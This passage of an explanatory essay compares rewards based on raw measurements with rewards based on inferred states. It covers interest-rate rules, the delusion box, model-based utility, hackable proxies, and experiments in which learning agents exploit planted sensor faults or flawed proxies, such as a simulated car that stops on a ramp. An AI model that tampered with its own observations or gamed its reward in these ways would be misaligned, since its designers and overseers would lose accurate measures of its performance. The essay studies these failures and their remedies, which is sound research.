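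Orphanides compared the rule with Federal Reserve policy since the early 1990s, using forecasts published at the time. The largest lasting difference was in 2021, when inflation was climbing after the pandemic and the Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero. Under the rule, the rate would have been more than 1 percentage point higher in every quarter of that year, and 1.6 points higher on average. The Federal Reserve had promised not to raise rates until the economy reached maximum employment, which is another unobserved quantity. In November 2021 its chair, Jerome Powell, said the conditions for raising rates had not been met "because we're not at maximum employment".

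This supports the rule, especially as Orphanides had first proposed it in 2003. But it is one episode, and a comparison with past policy doesn't show how the economy would have responded to the rule. The rule also relies on forecasts, so it replaces one derived quantity with another. The forecasts seem to help, since a version that the Federal Reserve publishes uses past inflation and unemployment instead, and its prescriptions swung erratically around the pandemic.

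### Interest-rate rules that programs learn

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to search for an interest-rate rule without fixing its form in advance. In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) estimated equations for the American economy from data for 1987 to 2007, then trained policies to meet targets for inflation and the output gap. The objective therefore contains the same unobserved quantity as the Taylor rule. If the gap in the training data is a later, revised estimate, the policy learns to rely on a number that officials would not have had when setting rates.

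The evaluation also assumes that the equations stay the same under the new policy. People might form different expectations if the central bank behaved differently, so the fitted equations could fail as Goodhart's did. The years 1987 to 2007 were also relatively calm, with no errors like those of 1975.

*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compares nine learning methods with a Taylor rule. The reward penalises squared errors in inflation and unemployment, so it requires a target for unemployment, and choosing one amounts to assuming a natural rate. Some versions hide part of the economy's state from the program, which is a step towards modelling mismeasurement. One of the simplest methods, a table of estimated values for each situation and action, performed best. Its average score was −615, but the spread was ±310, so the ranking may not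 be reliable.

Other researchers have left the output gap out of the reward. *ABIDES-Economist* (2024), a simulator in which households, firms and a central bank all learn, gives the bank this reward:

> reward = −(inflation − target)² + λ × (total production)²

The weight λ sets how much production counts. *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024) uses the same formula. The bank observes total production directly, so it does not need an estimate of potential output, which could be wrong. But the reward keeps rising with production, and because production is squared, each extra unit adds more than the last. Raising production from 10 to 11 adds 21λ, and raising it from 20 to 21 adds 41λ. Only the inflation term limits this, so if λ is too large, the bank can gain by accepting high inflation in exchange for more output.

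*Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England staff paper, has a similar title but addresses a different question. It uses learning to represent people who are not fully rational. In a 2021 version, the learner is a household that tries to maximise its own well-being while the central bank follows a fixed Taylor rule.

Rawat says reinforcement learning researchers are used to "simulator omnipotence" because they own the process that generates their data. In central banking, that control makes it easy to give a program more accurate numbers than any official has. A more realistic test would compute the reward from the true state of a simulated economy, as Orphanides and Williams did, and give the program only first estimates, with errors like those in past first estimates. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes the figures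 for output, unemployment and prices as they stood in each quarter since late 1965, so researchers could base the simulated errors on real ones, including those of 1975.

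## Learning agents: rewards on sensor readings or on inferred states

The programs that learned interest-rate rules could not alter the inflation figures in their rewards, but a robot or plant controller often has access to its own instruments. Researchers have studied what a capable learner would do with that access, first with mathematical arguments and later in simulations.

### A device for choosing observations

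In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, added an imaginary device, the "delusion box", to the standard model of a learning agent. The device sits between the world and the agent, and applies a function *d* that the agent writes as part of its action:

> observation received = *d*(observation from the world)

At first *d* changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it to receive any observations it chooses. In the water tank, for example, *d* could replace every thermometer reading with 90 degrees.

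A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of the observation. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and *m* the average reward it could earn without the box. If it uses the box to show a constant reward of 1, it expects at least *P*. If it doesn't, it expects at most *P* × *m* + (1 − *P*), which assumes the maximum reward in every world that has no box. The first figure is larger when

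> *P* > 1 ÷ (2 − *m*)

An agent that could earn 0.5 without the box will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. For an agent that could earn 0.9, the figure is 91 per cent. Exploring can bring *P* as close to 1 as necessary. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares using the box to a 1954 experiment in which a rat could push a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain.

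Ring and Orseau also consider an agent whose objective is a formula over all its observations so far, which makes it a derived quantity. This agent uses the box too, because the box can produce the shortest series of observations that satisfies the formula. Taking the median of several thermometers helped against a small heater, but the delusion box can change every reading without effort, so no formula over the readings can protect against it. Of the four kinds of agent in the paper, only the one that seeks new knowledge doesn't use the box constantly, since it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up.

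The agents in these arguments are idealised learners that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau present most of their results as informal arguments rather than theorems. The arguments identify an incentive, but they do not show how often a practical program would discover such a device.

### Utility over a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) replied that an agent's objective does not have to depend directly on its observations. The agent can first learn a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculate utility, its measure of success, from the variables in that model. Hibbard's agent has to infer the state of the world, whereas a simulator supplied the true state for the TCV plasma controller's reward.

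Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each either true or false. They change at every step:

> new *s* = true if exactly one of old *r* and old *v* is true (with a 1 per cent chance of the opposite value)
>
> new *r* = old *s*
>
> new *v* = old *r*

The agent has two observations, which normally show *s* and *v*. The agent does not observe *r* directly. At each step, it earns 1 if it sets an action variable to the same value as *r*, and 0 otherwise. It also has a switch, a simple delusion box, that makes both observations show values the agent chooses.

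During a training period, the agent experiments. With the switch off, the observations usually repeat a cycle of seven patterns. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in this cycle. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off, the cycle usually resumes as if it had never stopped. Something the agent doesn't observe must therefore store part of the position, and the simplest model that fits has a third variable that behaves like *r*. The designer defined the objective using "the environment variable that is not observed", which now matches one variable in the model.

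Because *r* always equals the previous value of *s*, an agent with the switch off knows *r* exactly and earns 1 at every step. With the switch on, it must predict *r* from its last real observations, and its predictions gradually get worse because *s* reverses at random. The probabilities below follow from Hibbard's rules.

| Steps with the switch on | Chance that the agent's best guess of *r* is right |
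|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 35 | 83% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 140 | 60% |
| 350 | 51% |

The agent can calculate these chances from its own model, so it expects less reward with the switch on. Choosing pleasant-looking observations doesn't help, because the model accounts for the switch, and under that model those observations carry no information about *s*. The model has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations, because a formula that received only the observations could not distinguish real ones from invented ones.

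The agent in this example leaves the switch off because it needs the information. Hibbard points out that if the world had no random reversals, an agent with an accurate model could predict *r* indefinitely and would not value further observations. Tampering would still not help the agent, but it would no longer harm it. Hibbard also acknowledges having shown the result for only two examples, without a proof for a broad class of agents.

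In the second example, the agent's objective is to predict, one step ahead, a variable that its sensor does show. It averages 0.875 with real observations and 0.5 with invented ones. So the protection comes from basing the objective on the variable behind the reading instead of on the reading, and the variable doesn't have to be hidden. A controller that aimed to raise the tank's temperature, as estimated by its model, would likewise gain nothing by warming one thermometer, provided the model included the small heater's effect.

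### Finding the variable and keeping it

The designer has to write the objective before the agent has learned its model, so the objective cannot refer directly to a variable in the model. Hibbard suggests that the designer supply a description, such as text, images or tables of numbers, for a program to match to something in the model. The description could be of a person's health, a country's inflation rate or the concentration of a pollutant, for example. Hibbard leaves the matching method to other research. In the example, the description works because exactly one variable is unobserved. In a larger model, it might fit several variables or none.

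The model could also be wrong. If the random reversals of *s* happened to fall on the steps when the agent set its action to true, the agent might conclude that its action controls *s*. Hibbard considers such coincidences very unlikely after long training in this small world. They are harder to rule out for an agent with thousands of variables and limited data.

Even a correct match between an objective and a variable in the agent's model can be lost when the model improves. Suppose a tank controller's objective refers to the single variable for water temperature in its first model. With more data, the controller learns that the water forms layers, and its new model has three temperature variables. The objective could now refer to their average, the temperature of the top layer or that of the layer beside the thermometer, and each would require different heating. Hibbard accepts that the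 match may change in this way as an agent keeps learning.

Hibbard proves that an agent will not choose to replace its utility function if it makes only changes that are strict improvements and nothing outside it can edit its program. The proof doesn't cover the tank, where the controller keeps the same objective and only what the objective's words refer to has changed.

### Proxies that an agent cannot exploit

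A designer might try to avoid these problems by choosing a reward that is safe to maximise even though it isn't the goal. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined such a reward. They call a proxy reward "unhackable" if no change of policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) increases the expected proxy reward while decreasing the expected true reward.

The definition is extremely strict. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) summarises the main result, which is that for any environment and any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. When every policy is available, the only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and rewards that rank all policies equally.

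For example, suppose a cleaning robot can divide an hour between cleaning a hall, cleaning a kitchen and standing idle. The owner values ten minutes of cleaning at 1 point in the hall and 2 in the kitchen. The proxy is nearly right, giving 1 point for the hall and 1.5 for the kitchen. If the robot has some idle time, it could spend 17 more minutes in the hall and 10 fewer in the kitchen. This would raise the proxy by 0.2 points and lower the goal by 0.3, so the proxy is hackable.

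But a robot that maximises this proxy will spend the whole hour in the kitchen, which is also the best result for the owner. So maximising a hackable proxy can be harmless, and the theorem doesn't predict how often it will cause harm in practice.

### When optimisation first helps and then harms

Karwowski and colleagues studied how the true reward changes as training raises the proxy. Suppose the robot's proxy now has its weights the wrong way round, giving 2 points per ten minutes for the hall and 1 for the kitchen. Training starts from an idle robot and always changes the schedule in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

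| Minutes in hall | Minutes in kitchen | Idle minutes | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 4 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |

While the robot has idle time, it can clean both rooms more, which raises both the proxy score and the goal score. Once the hour is full, it can raise the proxy score only by taking time from the kitchen, which lowers the goal score.

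The same thing happens in larger problems. The expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the possible frequencies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves the agent's frequencies through this shape until they reach a face, then along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Each new face changes the direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

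To estimate how common this is, the researchers generated small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them into proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. Proxies further from the true reward tended to produce larger falls, while the number of states made no clear difference. People don't choose objectives at random, so 19.3 per cent is not an estimate for real systems. The researchers measured each fall from the best point reached. The robot's final schedule, for example, is worse than the one at 40 and 20 minutes but still better than doing nothing.

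Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training in time. The rule represents the proxy and the true reward as directions and requires an upper limit θ on the angle between them. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its initial rate. For the robot with reversed weights, the angle is 37 degrees and sin θ is 0.60. When the hour is full, the rate drops to 0.32 of its initial value, so training stops with the goal at 8. With the nearly correct weights, the rate drops to 0.20, but the angle is only 7 degrees and sin θ is 0.12, so training continues.

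In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy might fall. Someone also has to know how far the proxy might be from the goal, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than θ.

Even a small error can do a lot of harm if the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give some reward for an intermediate state on the way to the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, after which the agent must wait about 100 steps for another chance, and the state just before the goal gives −1. An agent that keeps reaching the goal averages about 1 per step. If the proxy gives 5 for being in the intermediate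 state, an agent that stays there forever gets 5 per step from the proxy but a true reward of −1 per step. A designer could easily add such a reward to an index because the intermediate state is a good early sign of success.

### Sensor faults that pay a robot

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests learning agents on three standard simulated robots with faulty rewards. The researchers added a bonus to each robot's reward, written in the simulator's units.

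| Robot | What triggers the bonus | Bonus | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that reaches for a target | Keeping its tip in one small region for 15 steps | 50, paid once | A button that gives reward |
| Four-legged walker | Contact force above 400 at a speed above 3.5 | 10 × contact force | A motion sensor overloaded by hard footfalls |
| Two-legged runner | Front tip lower than −0.23 at a speed above 6 | 1 for each millimetre below zero | A speed sensor too close to the ground |

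By these formulas, the walker gets at least 4,000 points and the runner at least 230 for each step that triggers the fault. The researchers judged performance by the reward without the bonus, over ten runs of each task. The standard learning program pursued the bonuses. The walker, for example, moved less well than one trained on the correct reward, apparently because it is difficult to learn a stable gait while seeking hard impacts.

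These are simulated cases of measurement tampering, because the score rises without a matching improvement in movement. However, the experimenters built in the faults and chose how much reward they would give. The bonus comes from a line of code, not from a simulated motion sensor overloading. The results are good evidence that a learner can find and pursue a rewarding fault, but not that real sensors fail in ways that reward hard footfalls. BCOOLER's miscalibrated thermometer is a better example of a fault that nobody planted.

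The paper's remedy is to check surprising experiences before learning from them. The program first learns to predict rewards from experiences that contain no exploitation. When a new reward differs from the prediction, the program trains one copy of itself with the experience and one without. It then uses its current predictions to score how both copies would behave, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores lower. In all seven tasks, including four small grid worlds, agents with this check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the three robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

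A simpler version skips the check. The agent learns to predict rewards at the start, then freezes the prediction model and trains on its predictions instead of observed rewards. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three robot tasks. The prediction model was trained without the bonuses, so it didn't predict them.

The frozen model also caused failures. In one of the ten walker runs, the agent exploited errors in the model, driving the predicted reward far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed. In a grid world where a supervisor was always present early in training but only half the time later, nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run with the true reward.

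One of the grid worlds contains something close to a delusion box. The agent earns reward for watered tomatoes, which dry out at random, and a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The frozen model failed here because it predicted rewards from the observations that the bucket falsified. The full method succeeded only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. This supports Hibbard's argument that an objective should depend on the state behind the observations, although Hibbard's agent would have to learn that model itself.

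### Average speed instead of commuting time

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested rewards that agents can exploit without a sensor fault. In their best-known simulation, cars join a busy road from a ramp. A learning program controls some of the cars, and the rest follow a model of human driving. The goal is a short average commute with little acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commuting time with the average speed of all the cars.

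Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses the same simulation, describes the car as waiting there indefinitely.

Some invented figures show how keeping one car on the ramp can raise the average speed while lengthening the average commute. Suppose 20 cars each have to travel a kilometre. If one merges from the ramp, all 20 drive at 22 metres a second and take about 45 seconds. If it stays put, the other 19 drive at 25 metres a second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises to 23.75, even counting the stopped car as zero. But if that car needs an extra ten minutes, the average commute rises to 70 seconds. However long the car waits, its speed never counts as less than zero, but its commute keeps growing. Every speed reading is accurate, so this is formula exploitation.

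Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxy rewards in traffic control, epidemic control, insulin dosing and a video game. Five led to lower true reward as the agents became more capable, and in four of these the drop was sudden. Testing small networks would have given little warning of this. Checking beforehand whether the proxy and the true reward were correlated would not have been enough either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases studied. The exception was the merging task, where the correlation was negative.

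One harmless proxy, in the video game, rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived longer and also did better at the actual goal, scoring points, although some agents exploited a bug that stopped their plane at the start.

Later work tries to make a flawed proxy safer by keeping the agent close to known behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reused the traffic simulation with average speed, acceleration and the distance between cars in the proxy. Their agent prepares for the worst reward that would still have a correlation *r* with the proxy under ordinary driving. In effect it maximises the proxy minus a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, and the penalty's weight is

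> √(1 − *r*²) ÷ *r*

They used *r* = 0.3 for traffic, which gives a weight of 3.2, and *r* = 0.9 for insulin dosing, which gives a weight of 0.48. So the less the designer trusts the proxy, the more closely the agent keeps to familiar behaviour.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case scores than the method in *Correlated Proxies*, which uses a similar penalty. But they trained their agents to maximise the worst-case score, and on the true reward they describe their agents only as competitive with the older method. Results from the study of robots with sensor faults are a further objection to such penalties. In one of the study's grid worlds, no weight on the older method's penalty would have ruled out the exploit while still favouring the best legitimate policy in any of ten runs. In another, such a weight existed in at most six of the ten runs.

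### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an agent trained on a raw measurement with one trained on a derived quantity for the same task. In the traffic simulation, average speed and average commuting time are both calculated with simple formulas from measurements of many cars. The simulated robots' rewards already combined several quantities, such as speed and effort, before the researchers added the faults.

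The insulin simulation comes closer, because researchers have swapped the proxy and the goal. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for lowering a medical risk index and treated the expected cost to the patient as the goal. Larger networks reduced the risk but gave more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. Liu and colleagues used cost as the proxy and a measure of health risk as the goal. But both objectives are derived, because the expected cost includes a prediction of hospital visits. The reversal mainly shows that whether an agent has gamed its reward depends on which goal the researchers choose. For example, a patient who can afford the insulin might prefer the treatment that Pan and colleagues count as a failure.

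The experiment with the frozen prediction model comes closest to a direct test, because it compares observed and inferred rewards on the same robots. The inferred rewards did better, but the comparison favoured them because the planted faults changed only the observed reward and left the prediction model's inputs accurate. In the tomato garden, where the observations themselves were false, the inferred reward failed too. A fairer experiment would put the same faults into the readings that feed both kinds of reward and judge both agents by the simulator's true state.
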